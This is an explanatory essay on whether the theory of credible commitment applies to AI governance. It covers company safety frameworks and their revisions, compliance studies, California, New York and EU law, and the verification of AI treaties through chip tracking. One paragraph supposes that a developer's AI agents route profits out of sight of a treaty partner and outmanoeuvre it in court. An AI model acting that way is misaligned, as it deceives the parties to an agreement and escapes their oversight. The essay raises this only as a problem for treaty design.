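# Does the idea of credible commitment carry over to AI governance?

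## What makes a commitment credible, and an earlier dispute over borrowing the idea

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because whoever made it could not break it, or would be worse off for breaking it. Economists and political scientists developed the idea in work on bargaining, central banks, constitutions and arms control. It has since entered AI governance, the rules, pledges and agreements meant to keep AI development safe. AI companies have published promises about how they will handle dangerous models, and proposed treaties would have states restrict the most powerful systems, but such promises do little good if nobody can rely on them.

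Critics doubt that the idea of credible commitment carries over to AI governance. They argue that nobody enforces AI companies' promises and that the companies can change them. They also argue that some breaches could do damage that no later punishment could repair, and that a rule fixed today may be wrong in two years. These objections concern different parts of the original theory, so this section explains the theory first.

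### Why anyone would give up a choice

Precommitment means deliberately removing or penalising one's own future options to hold to a present plan. The usual illustration is Homer's Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would draw him to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast, stop their own ears with wax and ignore any later order to release him. Ulysses removed the option, but a penalty can have a similar effect, as in a case that the political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A clinic in Denver invited cocaine addicts to write a letter incriminating themselves and leave it with the staff, who would post it if a random test came back positive. One doctor addressed his letter to the state board that licensed him.

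Ulysses and the doctor were guarding against themselves, but Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, was more interested in how binding oneself affects other people. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay at most $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also saw that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A penalty therefore binds only if whoever holds it is hard to reach or unwilling to release the promiser.

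The house buyer gains at the seller's expense. Schelling reserved the word "promise" for a different case, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one would be tempted to cheat once the other had acted. Most pledges about AI safety are of this kind.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a related difficulty in economic policy. For example, a government that wants no houses on a flood plain may announce that it will build no levees there. But once houses are built there, protecting them is the better policy. People foresee this, so they build. The government's plan is time inconsistent because it is best to announce today but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

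Their main example was inflation. In their model unemployment is u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is its natural rate, x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expect and λ is a positive constant. Once a government has persuaded everyone to expect stable prices, it can push unemployment below u* with a burst of inflation. But people who understand this temptation expect the inflation and set wages accordingly. Expected and actual inflation end up equal, so unemployment stays at u* and prices rise anyway. The problem is discretion, which means deciding each case as it arises instead of following a rule fixed in advance. Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that the policymaker in their model is neither stupid nor evil, but that doing what is best at each moment leaves everyone worse off than following a rule would.

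*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to their Nobel prize, traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research. It says the reforms "arguably" helped to bring about the low inflation that followed.

### A condition for keeping a promise

Most promises by companies and governments are physically possible to break, so their credibility turns on cost. Suppose a promiser gains g by breaking a promise once, and then loses v in every later period because nobody trusts it any more. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the promiser gives to the next period relative to the present one. The later losses add up to vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, which comes to vδ/(1−δ). The promiser therefore keeps the promise if

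g ≤ vδ/(1−δ).

If g = 10, v = 2 and δ = 0.9, the loss is 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, which exceeds the gain of 10, so the promise holds. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI company. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, derives the same condition in different notation and rearranges it to show how patient the promiser must be. Here δ must be at least 10/12, or about 0.83. At 0.8 the loss falls to 8 and the promise fails. A company that thinks this year's race will settle everything has a low δ, however much it values its reputation in ordinary times.

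The formula assumes that distrust lasts for ever, which makes promises easier to believe. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a central bank that loses its credibility for only one period after each breach. With such a short punishment, a promise of zero inflation is not believable, because the gain from cheating today always exceeds the discounted loss tomorrow. But the bank can credibly announce an inflation rate as low as (1−δ)/(1+δ) times the rate under discretion, or about 5 per cent of it when δ is 0.9. So a promiser who cannot credibly make the ideal promise may still be able to make a useful one.

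The theory doesn't explain how long distrust lasts. Barro and Gordon showed that a promiser who can restore a lost reputation at once has no reason to protect it, but they had no satisfactory way to determine which longer duration would prevail. The duration matters because, in the worked case above, the loss outweighs the gain only if distrust lasts at least eight periods.

Five conditions follow for a promise that rests on cost.

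1. The promise is specific. If the limits are vague, Schelling observed, then when the moment comes both sides will find it convenient to agree that nobody has crossed them. He gave the example of the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that countries with sound policies would get more money. It had not settled what each country would get otherwise, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had kept its word, and the plan was not believed.

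2. Others can see a breach. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss in the worked case falls from 18 to 9, and breaking the promise pays. Where the thing that matters is hidden, Schelling's remedy was to attach the promise to something visible that stands in for it, as employers do when they pay a salesman by his sales instead of his effort.

3. Someone can make the breach costly. This may be an enforcer, a party other than the promiser that can detect a breach and punish it, or it may be a public whose trust the promiser needs. Schelling noted that the "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden, is what allows a corporation to borrow or sign a contract at all. Elster adds a case from employment. Workers will not believe a firm that promises to lay people off strictly by seniority, since in hard times it would rather keep its most productive staff. If the firm lets them form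 a union, the union can hold it to the promise. The union will also push for higher wages, and the firm may decide that credibility is not worth the price.

4. The promiser cannot simply rewrite the promise. Kydland and Prescott suggested that changes to economic rules should take effect only after two years, which would leave little room for discretion. Without some such obstacle the promiser can turn a breach into an amendment. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer for general readers, applies the point to laws against bailing out large banks: in a crisis the legislature will pass another law, as the US Congress did in 2008.

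5. Others can still punish the promiser afterwards. The 18 in the worked case consists entirely of later losses. If there are no later periods, or if the breach puts the promiser beyond anyone's reach, the sum is zero. Even a distant end can be enough to undo a promise: Barro and Gordon point out that their reputational mechanism fails if everyone knows when the game will stop.

### Elster and the constitution that binds itself

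The comparison between the state and Ulysses binding himself is old. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who wrote that kings follow Ulysses when they instruct their judges to disregard any unlawful order, even one from the king. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster had extended the comparison to modern democracy, suggesting that periodic elections, with no power to recall representatives in between, could be read as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. He later came to regret borrowing the idea.

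The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, Elster's friend and mentor, objected: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster came to think this was too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. In *My Most Regretted Statements* (2017), he lists the claim about elections among his mistakes and says that no electorate ever did anything of the kind.

*Ulises revisitado* gives his reasons. Many apparent cases of self-binding are actually cases of one group binding another. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. Louis XVI had no part in drafting that clause, which the assembly wrote because he had massed soldiers around it two years earlier. Similarly, if 51 per cent of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights but fears losing its majority,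 it can bind its future opponents by requiring a two-thirds vote to change those rights.

He also argued that a society has no outside party to hold it to its commitments, apart from international bodies with real powers, such as the International Monetary Fund. An heir who distrusts his own spending, by contrast, can buy a certificate that the bank will refuse to cash for a year. A society is also made up of many actors, and no group of citizens has a standing right to speak for everyone's long-term interest, whereas even a divided person has some part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest.

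Elster's withdrawal was partial. He still counted Hungary's decision in 1989–90 to create a strong constitutional court as explicit self-binding. He also still accepted the case for independent central banks, where a government hands a decision to people it cannot easily instruct. He preferred this to writing a monetary rule into the constitution, because a simple rule would adapt badly to events and one covering every contingency would be impossibly complex.

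Most of his objections do not apply to companies. A company has directors with legal authority to decide for it, and it can own assets, post a bond and lose a lawsuit. Courts, regulators and customers are separate from it, as the bank is from the heir. So a company can bind itself. An AI company that writes, interprets and amends its own safety rules has not yet done so. Its position resembles one that Elster found in China in the 1980s. The leadership may have wanted to assure farmers that they could keep the profits of reform, but it could not bind itself because it held all the power. Farmers often spent their gains instead of investing them. Unlike the Chinese leadership, the company has outside parties to whom it could give up some power.

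The objections apply better to states. No higher court can reliably compel powerful states, and a government that signs a treaty may be binding its successors or domestic opponents, who never agreed to it. Outside pressure can still work on a state that wants something from others. Elster credits the Council of Europe with much of the protection that Bulgaria's 1991 constitution gave minorities.

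Seip's remark applies to companies and states alike, but it is a weaker objection than it first appears. A leading AI company may well favour rules that burden its rivals, and a state may want a treaty mainly to slow another state down. In a reciprocal agreement, that wish gives each side a reason to accept limits on itself, because it gets limits on the other in return. Elster separates the question of why people adopted a provision from the question of whether it restrains anyone. A pledge that a company made to embarrass a competitor can still bind the company if it meets the five conditions. The remark does rule out treating the existence of a pledge as evidence that its maker wanted to be restrained.

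Elster also concluded that the Ulysses motive, restraining passion, matters least in constitutions, and the same is probably true of AI. A company is more likely to drop a safety promise out of calculation than on impulse. With a rival close and a safeguard late, it may decide that it would lose too much by waiting. The example of the firm and its union is therefore a better guide to this situation than Ulysses tied to the mast.

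### Three kinds of AI promise

The simplest promise at issue is made by a single company. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models; Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A framework may contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability. In a pause commitment, the company goes further and promises to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not ready. The company alone bears the burden of keeping that promise, while its competitors carry on.

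A joint pledge by several companies eases that problem, because the competitors slow down too. But it also creates a new temptation, since a company gains most by racing ahead while the others hold back. Each therefore needs to know what the others are doing, and the prospect that they will stop cooperating becomes part of the penalty v. Schelling considered a similar case, in which two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. He suggested splitting the sum into small instalments, so that each can test the other's good faith and neither risks more than one instalment.

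An agreement between states can bind companies that did not sign it, because governments can impose its terms by law. Such an agreement depends heavily on verification, which is how others check that a promise is being kept. Proposals often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which the restrictions apply. This is another example of Schelling's visible stand-in, since computing power is easier to measure than danger. Negotiators also have to decide whether to include an escape clause, which lets a party set its promise aside under stated conditions. An escape clause makes it easier for a cautious government to sign and leaves room to act on what people learn later, but it also gives the other parties a reason to believe the promise a little less.

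## Company pledges that their makers can rewrite

A common argument against AI companies' pledges runs as follows.

1. A promise is credible only if breaking it has a cost that the promiser does not control.
2. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, decide what they mean and amend them.
3. So the frameworks are statements of intent, and outsiders should trust them only as far as they already trust the company.

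The first premise follows from the theory, because Schelling's house buyer would gain nothing from a bet that he could cancel himself. The second is mostly accurate. But the conclusion needs a further step. A company that controls the wording of its promise doesn't control how its staff, its customers and governments respond when the wording changes. If they would penalize the company for a rewrite, the promise has some force even though the company is free to change it. But they have to notice the rewrite and care enough to act.

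### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and it has kept the old versions online. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they were, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a more dangerous model but could not yet put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the UK government, calls this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

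The company also said it might relax a model's safeguards if, say, defences against biological attack improved, but not because competitors had released equally dangerous models. It made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much wider escape clause. It let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk, though a year earlier it had refused to accept a competitor's carelessness as an excuse. In return, it promised to acknowledge how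 high the total risk was and to press the US government for regulation. It no longer promised to consult anyone in government before loosening its rules.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the promise to pause training, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decided whether the safeguards were good enough and settled any unintended ambiguity in the text. The board approved amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic set up the trust to elect some of the directors, so it has more influence than "consulting" suggests, but it had no veto over the policy.

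Anthropic responded to some early lapses under its policy partly by moving the rules towards what it had done. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late, for example, and the new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It had also failed to design some tests to show a required safety margin, and the new policy replaced that margin with a looser requirement. The lapses were small, and the company disclosed them itself when nobody else was likely to find them.

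In 2025 Anthropic changed two of its obligations shortly before they would have applied. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, which it now considered needlessly complex. In May it decided that its next security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of users, not theft by a few employees. That may be right, but outsiders can't rely much on a requirement that the company may weaken just before it applies.

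Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It also said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals, but described these as "not hard commitments". Fortune (2026) wrote that the rewrite left Anthropic "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before".

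Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, still includes two narrower promises to delay models that could largely automate AI research. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it believes its lead has gone. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay its own until it has matched them.

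Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A company would lose the most by keeping a promise to pause in that situation, and outsiders would probably most want to rely on the promise then. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision with the company.

Some recent changes, by contrast, take some decisions away from the chief executive, though the board can amend these provisions too. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

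OpenAI adopted its own escape clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

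This clause is tighter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. Outsiders can see a release, but they would struggle to check whether a rival was "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI also set some limit on how far its safeguards could fall. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. Clauses like these also tie each company's promise to the behaviour of its least careful competitor, so one reckless release could give several companies a reason to loosen their rules at once.

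### Whether the promise was ever binding

When Anthropic removed the pause commitment, an argument started about what it had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had expected this reaction. Writing in a personal capacity as an Anthropic employee, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

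Karnofsky is right about the power to revise. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would update the document periodically, and it set out a procedure for doing so. His point about the warning fits version 2.0 much better than version 1.0, whose only comparable provision concerned a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. A reader in 2023 had little reason to think ordinary commercial competition would be enough.

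People at the company also encouraged the stronger reading. Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 of the policy that it expected its next set of safeguards to be "difficult, binding constraints". The phrase is ambiguous, because economists call a constraint binding if it limits what someone does, whether or not anyone enforces it, but many readers would have taken it as a promise. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was describing the policy as a "voluntary framework".

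Anthropic kept the power to change its policy, so in that sense it had not bound itself. But people who took jobs or gave political support because of the promise could reasonably feel that the company had broken it. In the theory of credible commitment, a promise of this kind is only as strong as the penalty such people can impose. By the time the text changed, many of them had already made decisions they couldn't easily reverse.

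### Two attempts to measure the pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view of how companies treat their promises than the history of one policy can. It examined the 16 companies that had signed a set of eight commitments, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised.

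The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company was keeping its promises. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the commitments. The figures do not show that the companies broke about half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same without it.

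In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how the promises change. He collected the safety frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. He recorded whether each one had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. He then checked whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision alone.

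Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added. With those included, the share falls to just under half of all substantive changes. The 75 per cent figure alone therefore makes the trend look worse than it was, because companies were also expanding parts of their frameworks.

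Eight of the pairs came with a company account of the revision that Zhu could compare with the text. For 64 per cent of the substantive changes in these pairs, readers could not have fully identified the change from the company's account. In about half of those cases, the account at least mentioned the general kind of commitment affected. If such mentions count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 per cent. Companies did not fully disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

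One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI research accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The company removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic is the only developer that publishes marked-up comparisons showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, and Zhu found that Anthropic's own account of the changes did not fully identify 58 of the 86 substantive ones.

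The study has weaknesses. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Claude models ran the reliability checks, although their maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies studied. Zhu, the only human coder, wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and knew what he expected to find. The models that gave a second opinion agreed well with him on whether a commitment had weakened, but less well on whether the company had fully announced the change, so the 64 per cent figure is less reliable than the 75 per cent one. The method also counts every commitment equally, whether it is a promise to pause or a detail about reporting. Even so, the lenient figure implies that anyone who trusted the company's summary would have missed close to a third of substantive changes, and so could not have punished the company for them.

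### Reputation as an enforcer

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that a company has a reputation to lose. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes how he thinks this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

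This account comes from an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. It works better for spreading good practices than for punishing companies that retreat from them, because a researcher who dislikes a weakened promise has to find an employer with a stronger one. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the researcher would have no better employer to move to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes the related point that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough.

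In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause came nine months after the company had withdrawn its general promise to pause. A statement of intent can evidently be sincere, and a company may act cautiously without having bound itself. But nobody could have counted on this pause beforehand, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Amodei calls the company's latest steps voluntary and unilateral, says he hopes to formalise them over time, and proposes legislation that would cover the whole industry.

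AI companies also signed a joint pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House on 29 September 2026. The text includes no penalty for a breach. Any consequences would therefore have to come from the other signatories or the public, and experience with the 2023 commitments suggests that they would often be unable to tell whether a company had complied.

### What the law now enforces

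Laws are beginning to provide the enforcement that voluntary pledges lack. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that have annual revenues above $500 million and build the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the developer is complying.

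But the company may lawfully weaken those rules first. As Zhu explains, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must address but lets the developer decide how strict to be. The penalty is also modest, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and delaying a major model could easily cost more.

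The law may also enforce a different promise from the one the public has in mind. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Zhu found that the compliance framework had gone through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from the site that hosted them. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's published list of changes.

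New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act follows California's approach and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever is in their own frameworks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to follow their frameworks, explain how and why they have changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

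A breach of the framework does not automatically bring a fine under the Act, but it would be evidence that the company had failed in its legal duty. The same is true of weakening it. A European regulator can object that the revised framework no longer reduces the risk enough, whereas California's attorney general can only hold the company to the current text. Much therefore depends on how demanding the Commission is, since "systemic risk" can be interpreted in many ways.

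Companies can also try to influence the laws that bind them. Mowshowitz reports that a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Lobbying for a weaker law is still much harder than amending a company document, because legislators have to agree and opponents get a chance to speak.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every substantive change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would make reputation more effective, but a company could still adopt the weaker rule immediately. Kydland and Prescott addressed this problem in economic policy by suggesting a two-year delay before changes take effect. Two years is probably too long for AI, where a rule may need correcting quickly. A shorter delay that applied only to changes that weaken the commitment would let companies tighten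 their safeguards at once, and would give employees and regulators time to object while the old promise was still in force.

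## Treaties without an enforcer, and breaches that cannot be undone

California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, but it has no power over a laboratory in Beijing. A company that slows down at home may let a competitor abroad take the lead, which is why many people who worry about AI want treaties. Critics reply that nobody could punish a state that cheated, that nobody could detect the cheating, and that by the time anyone did, it would be too late. A treaty could survive one of these objections and still fail because of another, though people often treat them as one.

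### How arms control managed without an enforcer

No court or police force can compel a powerful state to keep a treaty, so arms control agreements have relied on the threat that if one side builds the banned weapons, the other will too. In the formula for keeping a promise, v is then the loss of the other side's restraint. This penalty doesn't require a judge, but it does require that each side can see what the other is doing.

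The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how well this can work and how it can fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. Each side counted the other's missiles at the start and sent observers to watch their destruction. For the first three years, each could make up to 20 inspections a year at short notice. The treaty also barred both sides from hiding missiles or interfering with the satellites used to find them.

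The right to inspect expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and by 2017 American officials said Russia had deployed it. According to US intelligence, Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

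By then, the threat of withdrawal had become a much weaker deterrent. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty denied it weapons that neighbours such as China were free to build, and President Trump also cited China's missiles when he announced that he would leave. As a third country armed, each side gained less from the other's restraint, which reduced v for both. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have the same weakness if another country became a serious competitor.

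So a treaty can work without an enforcer, as the INF Treaty did when it removed a whole class of weapons. But the United States first accused Russia of a breach five years before withdrawing. That delay was tolerable because a few units of new missiles did not settle the contest between the two countries. Five years is a long time in AI, where even ChatGPT has existed for less than that.

### Whether inspectors would have anything to inspect

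The physicist Steven Koonin, a former official at the US Department of Energy, thinks AI is much harder to check than missiles. His *Regulating AI Development* (2026) ranks dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because they require large plants and special materials, and tests leave traces in the ground and the air. Biological weapons are harder to detect because they need no huge factory, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a state might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own population before an attack. Koonin ranks AI as the hardest, arguing that training a model on rented computers looks just like forecasting the weather from outside, and that anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

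He adds that the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more decisive in war. Compliance would also be uneven, because outsiders can monitor open societies more easily than closed ones. And a government that held AI back would be asking its citizens to forgo better medicine and higher crop yields, which is harder than asking them to forgo a bomb. He concludes that a comprehensive treaty would be futile.

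Koonin is right about finished models and small training runs. He is less convincing about the largest runs, which need data centres big enough to see from space and chips that only a few companies can make. He still favours narrow agreements, such as those on weapons that fire without human control and AI designed to attack nuclear command systems, partly because he thinks they would be easier to verify. But software determines whether a drone needs a person's approval before firing, and that would probably be harder for an inspector to check than whether a data centre exists. His better argument for these agreements is that states would give up little of value by signing them.

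### Why hidden chips are the weak point

How well a treaty can be enforced depends largely on how long dangerous AI will need large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what happens to a treaty with a compute threshold as the computing power needed for a violation falls. It divides enforcement into three tasks.

1. Inspectors must stop the chips they already monitor from being used for banned work.
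2. They must make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
3. They must find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

Monitoring known chips stays feasible as the threshold falls, because inspectors can check each one and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. Tracking new chips also stays feasible, at least for now, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

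Hidden chips are much harder to find at smaller sites. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, the power drawn by roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, which detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state actively hiding a site would make their task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

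Paper trails help to some extent. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But ownership records don't show where a chip is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

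The damage a hidden site could do depends on where a treaty sets its limit on training. Four of the proposals set a hard limit on the number of operations used to train a model, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can realistically perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about 80 years to reach the highest limit, but only a month to reach the lowest. Better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computing, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit. Today's satellites might be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ but not the lower limit that replaces it.

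Koopmanschap and Barten argue, however, that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, nobody could add to a hidden stock, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. The hidden chips would also wear out, though better algorithms would let the surviving ones do more. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find, which is a good reason to begin tracking before there is a treaty.

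The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It does not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what anyone would do after finding a violation.

### When punishment comes too late

Even when everyone can see a breach, the threat of a response deters cheating only if the response hurts enough. In the earlier worked case, a promiser gained 10 by cheating and then lost 2 in every later period. With δ = 0.9, the discounted losses totaled 18, so the promise held. With δ = 0.5, they total only 2 × 0.5/0.5 = 2, which is less than the gain from cheating. For the promise to hold again, the others would have to inflict a loss of 10 in every later period, five times as much as before.

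A low δ can mean that the others may lose their power to punish, even if the promiser is patient. Suppose a state gives the next period a weight of 0.9, but sees only a 5/9 chance each period that the others will keep their power to punish it into the next. Its effective δ is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

A state with a large enough lead in AI might be able to disable its rivals' weapons or outgrow their economies. Sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly matter to it. A company with such a lead might become so important to its government that no regulator dared to act against it. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which two great powers each have an even chance of winning such a lead. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every doubling of its resources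 equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore do much better by agreeing in advance to take 5,000 each. But once one of them knows that it is winning, it can double its share by breaking the agreement. This is an extreme form of time inconsistency, because the breach also removes the other side's means of responding.

Promises made before advanced AI exists and due afterwards are also weak because AI agents may be the ones carrying them out. Suppose two leading developers agree to adopt the same safety measures and share the eventual profits, so neither has a reason to race. If one then tells its AI agents to make its shareholders as rich as possible, the agents might earn money outside the company and send it straight to the shareholders, so the partner never finds the profits it was promised. They might also be able to outmanoeuvre the partner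 in court. A partner that foresees this will not sign. The developers could agree to use only agents trained to obey the law and the agreement, and let a neutral inspector check them, but this would require a reliable way to inspect an agent's motives. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, also lists the later enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the main obstacles to AI treaties.

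### Making do with less punishment

Some people think that an AI treaty would hardly need punishment. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state close to winning a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, might provoke its rivals to attack first. The state might also lose control of the system, or the few people in charge of it might gain enough power to end democracy at home. If governments understand these dangers, each would rather hold back than race, provided its rivals hold back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

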